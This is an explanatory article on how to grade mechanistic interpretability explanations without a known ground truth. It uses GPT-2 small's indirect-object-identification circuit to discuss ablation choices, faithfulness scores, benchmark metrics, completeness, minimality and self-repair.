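# How to grade an interpretability explanation when the true mechanism is unknown

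## What is being graded, and why there is no answer key

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers study the network's internal parts and propose an explanation, which is an account of how those parts produce some behaviour. A behaviour is what the network does on a stated set of inputs, as measured by a stated score. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A programmer could in principle check the result against the original source code, but a neural network has no original source code to check an explanation against.

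The field has not settled on a substitute for an answer key. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics among the field's main problems, and Barez, Wu and colleagues still found no widely accepted standard in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each position in the text starts out as a list of numbers that represents the token there, and each layer of the network adds to that list:

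h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the list at one position after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and f(l) is what its MLP adds. Researchers call the running total h the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the usual reference for treating it as a channel that all the parts share. Since every part only adds to the stream, the final total is the starting list plus everything the heads and MLPs have written. That is why it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed. (The network also rescales the numbers between steps, which most accounts leave out.)

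An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at that position and each earlier one. These comparisons produce attention weights that sum to one. The head uses them to mix information from those positions, then adds the result to the stream. Saying that a head "attends to" a word means only that the word's position gets a large attention weight. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time and transforms the information accumulated there. The numbers that any component outputs on a given input are its activations. They change with the input, while the network's own weights stay fixed once training ends.

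After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

### The running example

Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the natural next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence and John is its subject, so the task of completing such sentences is called indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this task, using prompts generated from 15 sentence templates filled in with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

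Their main score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The softmax divisor is the same for both names and cancels out, so the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. The probability of the correct name averaged only 49%, because many words other than the two names can follow "for".

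The task also needs control prompts, which keep the grammar without the problem to solve. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives this example: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name is repeated, so there is no right answer.

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. In their account, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) at the final word, "for", carry this signal into the queries of the name mover heads, which then give less weight to both Johns. The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and, because they copy what they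 attend to, raise its logit. Two further classes, previous token heads and induction heads, provide information about the repetition by another route. With backup heads and a class that lowers the right answer's logit, the circuit comes to 26 of the model's 144 heads.

The proposed circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running unchanged, so any grade for the circuit applies to its 26 heads with all the MLPs in place.

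GPT-2 small is tiny and old by current standards, but Miller and colleagues call its IOI circuit the most studied circuit in any language model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues were still building test cases from it in October 2026, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*

### Three forms of explanation

The IOI account is really three explanations in one, and they make different claims.

One kind of explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is said to carry out the behaviour. The components may be attention heads, MLP layers, single neurons, or features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to some concept. A circuit on its own only claims where in the network the behaviour is computed, so someone could list the right 26 heads without knowing what each one does.

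Another kind of explanation is an algorithm mapped onto the network. The researcher has to supply the algorithm's steps and an alignment map, which specifies where in the activations each variable is stored. For IOI, one variable is the position of the first "John", and its proposed location is the output of the S-inhibition heads at "for". This claim is riskier than a list of heads because it implies that overwriting the stored position with another one should redirect the name movers in a predictable way. The theory behind such mappings is called causal abstraction.

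The remaining form is a description in words, such as "this head copies the name it attends to". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that a description can cover what makes a component activate or what happens downstream when it does, and should preferably cover both. They also stress that a description is a hypothesis until someone validates it, and criticize the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions.

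*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise separates finding a circuit from giving its parts a human-readable meaning. This matters for grading because a good grade on one form of explanation does not carry over to another. The 26 heads could be the right ones but have the wrong labels, or the network could follow the three-step algorithm but store its variables in different places from those proposed.

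### Ablation, and how to measure its effect

Most of the tests involve changing an activation and observing how the output changes. Ablation means replacing an activation to remove its information about the input. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. It is the simplest option but also the crudest, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later components may rely on the activation's average value as a kind of constant, and zeroing the activation removes both that constant and the information the activation carries.

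Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps information that is constant, so the set needs to be chosen carefully. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts, separately for each template so that each position kept the same grammatical role. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would still have carried the fact that a name was repeated, which is half the solution, because every one of those prompts contains a repeated name.

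Resampling ablation replaces an activation with the one from a run on a single other input. It is a form of activation patching, the general technique of copying activations between runs. The information it removes depends on how the two prompts differ, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show for IOI in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Changing the names but keeping the pattern of repetition shows where the network represents the names' identities. Making Mary the repeated name instead of John traces both the identity and the position of the indirect object. Using three unrelated names disturbs everything specific to the task, so it is the right replacement for confirming a whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer copied activations to zeros or averages, partly because they tend to keep the network closer to its normal operating conditions.

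The effect of an ablation also needs a score. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, rescaled so that 1 stands for the intact network on the original prompt and 0 for its output on the altered prompt. The limitation is that it covers two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. KL divergence covers all of it. If P is the intact network's probability distribution over next tokens and Q the distribution after the change, then

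KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

with the sum running over every token t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Logit difference and KL divergence can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose the intact network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50, "John" 0.10, and everything else together 0.40. After an ablation, these probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94. "Mary" is still five times as likely as "John", so the logit difference is unchanged. But the network now rarely produces either name, and the KL divergence is about 1.04, treating everything else as a single outcome and using natural logarithms. Whether this counts against an explanation depends on whether the explanation was meant to cover the choice between the two names or the whole output.

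### Why a trained network has no answer key

Developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a loss, which is a number for how badly the network predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights, well over a hundred million in GPT-2 small, in small steps that lower the loss. In this kind of training the loss depends only on the outputs, so two internal arrangements that give the same outputs get the same loss, and training leaves no record of which one the network ended up with. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

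The model's weights are completely open to inspection, but they don't provide an answer key. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 small can recompute every activation exactly, but the result is a very long list of multiplications and additions, with no label on the step that eliminates the repeated name. An explanation adds that label, and the arithmetic alone does not confirm that the label is correct.

Knowing what task a network performs does not tell us how it performs it, either. Sharkey and colleagues recall the case of a small transformer trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. With a clock, a person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if the total passed twelve. The network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which decompose a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Some networks have a known mechanism because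 somebody set their weights by hand. They are valuable for checking methods, but they are not the networks that anyone needs explained.

Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all. A researcher can describe the same circuit by the words its attention heads attend to or by the matrices that produce the attention. Several descriptions may fit every observed cause and effect, in which case there could be more than one right answer.

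Without an answer key, graders may accept an explanation because it is convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard warning against this. They call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible explanations of a model's decisions, but they may not be faithful. The worst case they describe is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of how the model reached it.

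Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should not be measured by human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need it. They also reject the task's correct answers as a standard, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. For example, the IOI explanation that GPT-2 small discards the repeated name does not cover the 0.7% of prompts where the model prefers the subject. Better performance by people who use an explanation is also weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn from the highlights when to trust the model, but nothing about how it decides.

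This strict position rules out asking people whether an account looks right, but it allows experiments that derive a prediction from the account, intervene on the network and check whether the prediction comes true. Such evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available measures of faithfulness are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against expecting a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the network on some inputs, and we should ask how faithful it is and on which inputs.

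*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims about circuits, which includes evidence of sufficiency and necessity, held-out data and comparison with null baselines. Extended to the other forms of explanation, the questions open to a grader are these:

1. Does the proposed circuit reproduce the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated?
2. Does it omit anything the network uses, or include anything the network does not need?
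3. Does the behaviour survive when a researcher swaps activations between all the inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent?
4. If a researcher copies the value of an internal variable from one run into another, does the output change as the algorithm predicts?
5. How much of the behaviour does the explanation account for, given its length?
6. Does it hold on inputs that played no part in finding it, including those the network gets wrong?
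7. Can someone who has only the written description of a component predict its activations?
8. Would a random network or a random circuit have earned the same grade, and does the method find a mechanism that somebody planted on purpose?
9. Does the explanation help anyone do a task better than they could without it?

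## Faithfulness: running the proposed circuit on its own

If a circuit carries out a behaviour, the behaviour should persist when a researcher disables the rest of the network. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's output then matches the full network's. Researchers can run this test without knowing the true mechanism because the network's own output is the standard.

An older shortcut was to count how many components a proposed circuit shared with one that researchers had worked out by hand. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared two automatic methods and found that one produced more faithful circuits than the other, even though both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with the hand-made ones. They concluded that measuring overlap cannot replace running the circuit.

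### The procedure and two formulas

A researcher can run the test on whole components or on the connections between them. Hanna and colleagues use connections. In their version every attention head and MLP is a node, and because all nodes share the residual stream, an edge runs to each node from every earlier one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by this count. The test then goes as follows:

1. Choose prompts that produce the behaviour, and pair each with a corrupted prompt that removes or changes the answer. For IOI, they changed the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely.
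2. Choose a score, such as the logit difference.
3. Run the full network on both prompts. Note both scores and save the activations from the corrupted prompt.
4. Run the original prompt again, but feed in the saved corrupted activation at every edge outside the circuit.
5. Score the output and compare it with the full network's score.

In step 4, the input to a node v is

input(v) = Σ [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ]

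where the sum runs over all earlier nodes u. The switch i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. z′(u) is the saved corrupted output of u, and z(u) is its output in the current run. That output can differ from the one in an ordinary run, because u may itself have received some corrupted inputs. With every switch on, the formula gives the full network on the original prompt. With every switch off, it gives the network on the corrupted prompt, and researchers call this the empty circuit.

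Two formulas turn the comparison into a grade. Let M be the full network's average logit difference, C the circuit's and E the empty circuit's. Then

plain ratio = C / M

normalised score = (C − E) / (M − E)

Wang and colleagues used the plain ratio and reported 87% for their IOI circuit, a logit difference of about 3.1 compared with the full network's 3.56. The two formulas agree when E is zero. E is roughly zero for IOI if the replacements come from three-name prompts, because these don't favour either name. The formulas give different scores when the corrupted prompt favours the wrong name. Suppose M is 4 and the corrupted prompts swap the roles of the two names, so that E is −4. A circuit that gives both names equal logits has a logit difference of 0, so its plain ratio is 0% but its normalised score is 50%.

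Both formulas can give scores above 100%. A circuit that left out the IOI heads that lower the right answer's logit could give the right name a larger advantage than the full network does. Hanna and colleagues point out that choosing only the edges that help the right answer gives a better-performing circuit but discards parts that matter because they work against that answer. A score of 120% is therefore as far from matching the full network as a score of 80%.

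### Six choices in the test

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared the procedures in seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They described each procedure as a set of six choices.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: what counts as a part | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, features | attention heads |
| Component: what the ablation changes | a node, an edge or a branch | nodes |
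| Replacement value | zero, mean, resampled activation, random noise | mean |
| Token positions | all positions, or only specified ones | specified ones |
| Direction | destroy the original signal, or restore it in a corrupted run | destroy |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside it |

Ablating a node changes what every later node receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later node receives. Ablating a branch is even more specific, changing only one complete path from input to output. The number of these paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so branch ablation is often impractical.

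Token positions matter because Wang and colleagues specified where in the sentence each head acts. A test that matches their specification leaves a circuit head intact at its own position and ablates it at all others.

The interpretation of a test depends on both the starting prompt and which components are changed. The procedure above runs the original prompt and ablates everything outside the circuit, which should leave the behaviour intact. A researcher can also start from the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's original activations, which should bring the behaviour back. Researchers call both results faithfulness, but the restoring version is less strict because the restored signal can also travel through edges outside the circuit. A researcher can instead run the original prompt and ablate the circuit itself, which should destroy the behaviour. This tests whether the circuit is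 necessary, not whether it is sufficient.

### What happened to the 87%

Miller and colleagues reran the IOI test on the same circuit with different ablation choices. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using resampled activations from the three-name prompts gave lower scores than using averages, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Depending on the combination, the score could be above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

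Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so the combination closest to their claim is edge ablation at specified positions. The circuit's median score on this test was well over 100%, meaning it overshot the full network, while the 87% came from a looser test.

The score also depended on smaller details that have nothing to do with which heads are in the circuit. It was higher for prompts that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than for prompts that mention it second. It also rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts averaged, and the original test had used only about seven per template.

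As with IOI, the score of another circuit in the study depended on the ablation method. This circuit completes Python documentation in a small four-layer transformer, and its discoverers had tested it by resampling nodes. Miller and colleagues found that it scored much better when they ablated edges with averages than with resampled values, so its discoverers might have trusted it more or less depending on which method they had tried.

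### Averages and individual prompts

Even with all six choices fixed, the researcher has to combine the results from many prompts. Consider an invented case with two prompts.

| | Full network | Circuit | Circuit / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.5 | 111% or 150% |

Dividing the average logit differences gives 2.5 / 2.25, or 111%. Averaging the two percentages gives 150%. The circuit is the same in both calculations, and its only error is half a logit on prompt B.

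The gap arises because the ratio of means weights each prompt's percentage by the full network's logit difference. Prompt A gets a weight of 4/4.5 and prompt B only 0.5/4.5. The mean of ratios weights them equally, so a prompt on which the full network's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the result. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues computed the mean of ratios for the same IOI circuit, they got substantially higher percentages.

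They also scored each prompt separately. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual prompts. Errors on individual prompts can cancel out completely in an average. If the network's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 0 on one and 8 on the other, both formulas give 100%, although the circuit is badly wrong on both prompts. A good average may also conceal a failure on the few prompts that the network itself gets wrong.

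Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that most of this spread is harmless. They measured the raw gap between circuit and network alongside the ratio. The most extreme ratios came from prompts where the network's own effect, the denominator of the ratio, was close to zero. On those prompts the raw gap tended to be smaller than elsewhere. The pattern held for three tasks in two small models. It also persisted when they found a separate circuit for every prompt, so it was not just due to one circuit suiting some prompts better than others.

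This convincingly explains the outliers. If the network's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the ratio is 10,100%, but that doesn't mean the circuit has failed badly. The explanation is less reassuring about offsetting errors on prompts where the network has a clear preference, because the denominator there is not small. Reporting the typical size of the raw gap would distinguish the two cases. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

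### The argument over replacement values

The replacement value has caused the most argument of the six choices. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, advised against zero and mean ablation in 2022, when it introduced causal scrubbing, a more demanding test built on resampling. Hanna and colleagues summarise the objection that these replacements may fall outside the range of activations the network normally produces, which may break the network even if the ablated part was unimportant. In that case, a low score would reflect damage from the test rather than a gap in the circuit.

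Replacing a component's output with its average, like replacing it with zero, can give later layers a value they were not trained to handle. Suppose a component outputs +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones. Its average over a balanced set of prompts is 0, which it never outputs on any real prompt. A resampled activation would always be +1 or −1.

Resampling has its own drawback because it brings in information from the other prompt. Miller and colleagues tested, among others, a proposed circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole language model, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, as random guessing would. When they resampled the whole model, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so carried a specific wrong answer. A circuit tested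 with resampling has to outweigh that wrong answer, whereas under mean ablation it only has to supply the right one.

The IOI scores and the sports example suggest that a grader can't rely on mean ablation giving similar results to resampling, although Hanna and colleagues expected it to in practice. Resampling doesn't reproduce normal conditions either, because the retained components receive a mixture of signals from two prompts. Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two equally large circuits can score higher on faithfulness under any of the three replacements, though how often this happens depends on the replacement.

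Miller and colleagues instead conclude from the disagreement that there is no single correct replacement value, because the value partly defines the task. Averages over three-name prompts keep the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right one. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit must also include the components that work out that a name should come next. The choice therefore depends on whether the explanation should cover those components, which requires zeros, or only the choice between the names, for which averages are appropriate.

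Their clearest evidence comes from a network whose mechanism is known. The tool Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer, with no training. The X-Proportion program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiled network has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the first MLP and the second attention head.

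The dispute is over the edge that runs directly from the input to that attention head. The head uses this edge only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling replaces them with identical values, the output doesn't change, and the edge is excluded from the circuit. Setting the edge to zero erases the positions and damages the output, so under that test the edge is part of the circuit. There are therefore two correct circuits, even though the program is fully known.

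In an earlier evaluation of three automatic circuit-finding methods, the reference circuits included the edges that zero ablation requires, but the methods used resampling or an approximation to it. None of them fully recovered the reference circuits. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on edges and used the edges that resampling requires as the reference. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

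The example shows that two ablations can give different results without either being wrong, but it doesn't answer Redwood's objection. In a compiled network every number has a known meaning, so it is clear what zeroing the edge removes. In a trained network a zero may also disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the task, and the score can't separate that damage from the loss of information. For IOI, where the claim is about choosing between two names, replacements from three-name prompts match the claim and carry less of this risk. Miller and colleagues do think the explanation itself settles two of the choices: a circuit specified as edges needs edge ablation, and one specified at certain positions needs a test at those positions.

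### Scoring circuits across sizes

The full network is always 100% faithful to itself, so a faithfulness score means little unless you also know the circuit's size. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recovered at least 85% of the network's performance with 1–2% of its edges. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a public test of interpretability methods released in 2025, instead scores a series of circuits of different sizes.

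Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the scoring. A method ranks the network's parts by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 50%, and computes the normalised faithfulness f at each size, using activations from a paired prompt as replacements. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Two numbers summarise the resulting curve, where k is the proportion of the network in the circuit:

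CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve from 0 to 1, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1 over the same range, so 0 is best. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding parts that help the network do a task well, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one. CMD is therefore more relevant for grading an explanation.

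By late 2025, the best CMD scores for IOI were between 0.01 and 0.03 on all four models, while random rankings scored around 0.7. On the harder set of school science questions, the best score for Llama 3.1 was 0.18. The top CPR score for IOI in GPT-2 small, however, was 2.43, so the circuits had, on average across sizes, well over twice the full network's effect.

One established method, a gradient-based estimate of each edge's importance, had a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on that task. No single series of circuits could have both scores. The area between a curve and 1 is at least as large as the difference between the curve's average and 1, so a CPR of 1.85 implies a CMD of at least 0.85. The two scores come from different circuits, though a reader could easily take them for grades of one explanation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes the CPR test as selecting the edges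 that help the right answer most, and the CMD test as selecting edges by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding parts that work against the right answer. Such parts have large effects, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The objection has some merit for the smallest circuits, which may include a harmful part before the helpful parts that offset it. But the full network also contains the harmful parts, and an explanation that omits them wrongly explains why the network isn't more confident.

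MAttr, a method that learns a ranking by training on circuits of random sizes, had the highest score on the benchmark's leaderboard as of September 2026. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 5.6 for MAttr and 1.95 for the runner-up. If that score is CPR, the paper's main metric, then the same circuits must have an average CMD of at least 4.6, several times worse than a random ranking. They would be very good at producing the right answer but would match the network poorly.

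Arora and colleagues themselves identify two flaws in CPR. Logit differences have no upper limit, so overshoot at some circuit sizes can offset poor faithfulness at others. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, because half of the horizontal axis lies between 50% and 100% of the network. A random ranking gets about 0.25 from that half because the circuit eventually includes everything. They therefore added a measure called compactness, which tracks how often the circuit still ranks the right answer above the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight. MAttr scores well on compactness, though a standard gradient method matches or slightly beats MAttr in some settings.

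To examine the overshoot, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, scored the circuits released for MAttr on the benchmark's public test set, treating whole components as the parts. They found that most of MAttr's lead in CPR came from faithfulness above 1. Across twelve combinations of model and task, MAttr's average CMD works out at about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own method. They have an interest in the result because their method competes with MAttr, but they also report that MAttr's faithfulness rises slightly earlier as circuits grow. MAttr therefore wins on their own summary measure, which caps faithfulness at 1 and emphasises small circuits.

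The capped summary can change which ranking scores higher, even when overshoot is slight. In one example from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the first ranking recovers much of the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second recovers nothing until the circuit reaches about 1% of the network, then slightly overshoots. The second ranking scores higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and on 1 − CMD (0.95 to 0.94), but the first scores higher on the capped summary (0.76 to 0.59). They recommend reporting several summaries of each curve, along with a measure of the effect of removing the circuit.

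## Completeness and minimality: what is missing and what is unnecessary

Faithfulness cannot rule out unnecessary parts, since the full network gets a perfect score. It cannot rule out missing parts either, because a small circuit can match the network's output while omitting parts the network uses. Wang and colleagues therefore also graded their IOI circuit on completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it includes every part the network uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary parts.

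### The two definitions

Let F be the average logit difference, M the full network and C the circuit. K is any set of parts taken from the circuit. C∖K is the circuit with K ablated as well, and M∖K is the full network with only K ablated. The incompleteness score for K is

| F(C∖K) − F(M∖K) |

and a complete circuit has a low score for every possible K. When K is empty, the score is just the gap between circuit and network, so faithfulness is one case of this test. The other cases check whether the two still match after the same damage.

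For minimality, take one part v of the circuit and a set K that doesn't contain it. The score is

| F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K) |

which is the change from removing v once K has gone. A circuit is minimal if every part has at least one K that makes this score high.

Wang and colleagues explain the definitions with a network that contains two identical chains of components, either of which is enough for the task. Suppose the logit difference is 4 if at least one chain works and 0 otherwise. A circuit consisting of the first chain scores 4, the same as the network, so it is perfectly faithful. But if K is that whole chain, removing K takes the circuit's score to 0 and leaves the network's at 4, because the network still has the second chain. The incompleteness score is the difference, 4. A circuit with both chains is complete. It is also minimal, even though removing one component from the first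 chain changes nothing while the second chain is intact. If K is the second chain, then once K is removed, removing that component takes the score from 4 to 0.

A circuit that includes the whole network is perfectly faithful and complete, because F(C∖K) equals F(M∖K) when C is M. Minimality is the only one of the three criteria that counts against it.

### How the IOI circuit did

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the network on many prompts. Wang and colleagues instead looked for subsets likely to expose a gap between the two. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), and ran a greedy search. The search builds K one head at a time, each time choosing from a few random heads to widen the gap.

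Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave low incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, nearly as large as the network's entire logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore fails the completeness test as defined. These subsets mixed heads from several classes (one had two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head), and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing. The low scores on random subsets are weak evidence of completeness, because a random subset contains about half the circuit, and removing that much may break both the circuit and the network, which also produces a low score.

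In the minimality test, removing any head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the network's original value for some choice of K. This is a lenient standard, because the researchers choose K separately for each head. For each of two backup heads, they chose a K that included the name movers and both heads that work against the right answer, and even then removing the backup head only lowered the circuit's score from 0.45 to 0.41. The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so a head can pass even if removing it has the opposite of the expected effect. One name mover is supposed to raise the right answer's logit, but with the other two already gone, removing it increased the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Statistical tests that compare a component with randomly chosen ones give a less arbitrary cutoff than 1%. Minimality also counts every part equally, regardless of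 how many bits it takes to describe what the part does.

### Backup heads and negative heads

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the heads that write the right answer into the residual stream, and expected the behaviour to collapse. But the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to write the name instead. They added the eight with the largest effects to the circuit as backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, while the rest attend to both names equally or attend more to the subject.

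The circuit also includes two negative name movers, which attend to the right name and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them does on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and suppresses it. This stops the model from copying too confidently. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

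A circuit can omit the backup and negative heads and still score well on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit that left out both classes and kept only some of the duplicate token and induction heads. It had 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and was about as faithful. The naive circuit did worse on the completeness test when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, because the network kept much more of the behaviour than the naive circuit did after the same removals. When a greedy search chose which heads to remove, both circuits did about equally badly.

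### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on general text. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit without going through any later component. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower the logit by about that amount, so they define

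self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads and found that several families of models compensated for the loss, mostly in later layers. This self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes it overcompensated, so the model did better without the head. Some of it comes from normalization rather than from backup components. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits. They estimate that this rescaling restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect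 on average, but treat the figure as a rough indication.

Self-repair can also come from a later component that was cancelling part of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The negative name movers work this way because they have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in IOI. The backup heads work differently, since they have little negative effect before the ablation and start to help only after it.

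All of this undermines the simplest test of necessity, which is to remove a part and see whether the behaviour suffers. Removing the three name movers together reduces the behaviour by 5%, and removing a backup head has almost no effect. Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery is mostly unaffected, because it only has to decide whether a part belongs in the circuit, and a few parts matter so much more than the others that their effects stand out even when heavily reduced. Borderline parts can still be misclassified, and the argument fails where repair is nearly total, as it is for the name movers.

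Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that this problem can be impossible to solve by examining one part at a time, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact network. They instead measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A backup's effect grows from small to large, while an irrelevant head has no effect either time and a head that always matters has a similar effect both times.

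This ranking placed a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the network is disrupted. Adding the top-ranked heads to an incomplete IOI circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. About half the gap remains, and the researcher has to know which part of the circuit to remove first.

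*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for missing parts by treating a backup as one input to an OR gate. Corrupting one input to an OR gate changes nothing, because the other still works, but restoring one input in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. With an AND gate, corrupting one input removes the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Using both kinds of intervention therefore finds parts that either would miss alone. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for missing parts more directly, by deleting the circuit's edges and running the search again on what is left. In four models the second search found almost nothing, which is evidence against a second compact circuit but not against a backup spread thinly over many edges.

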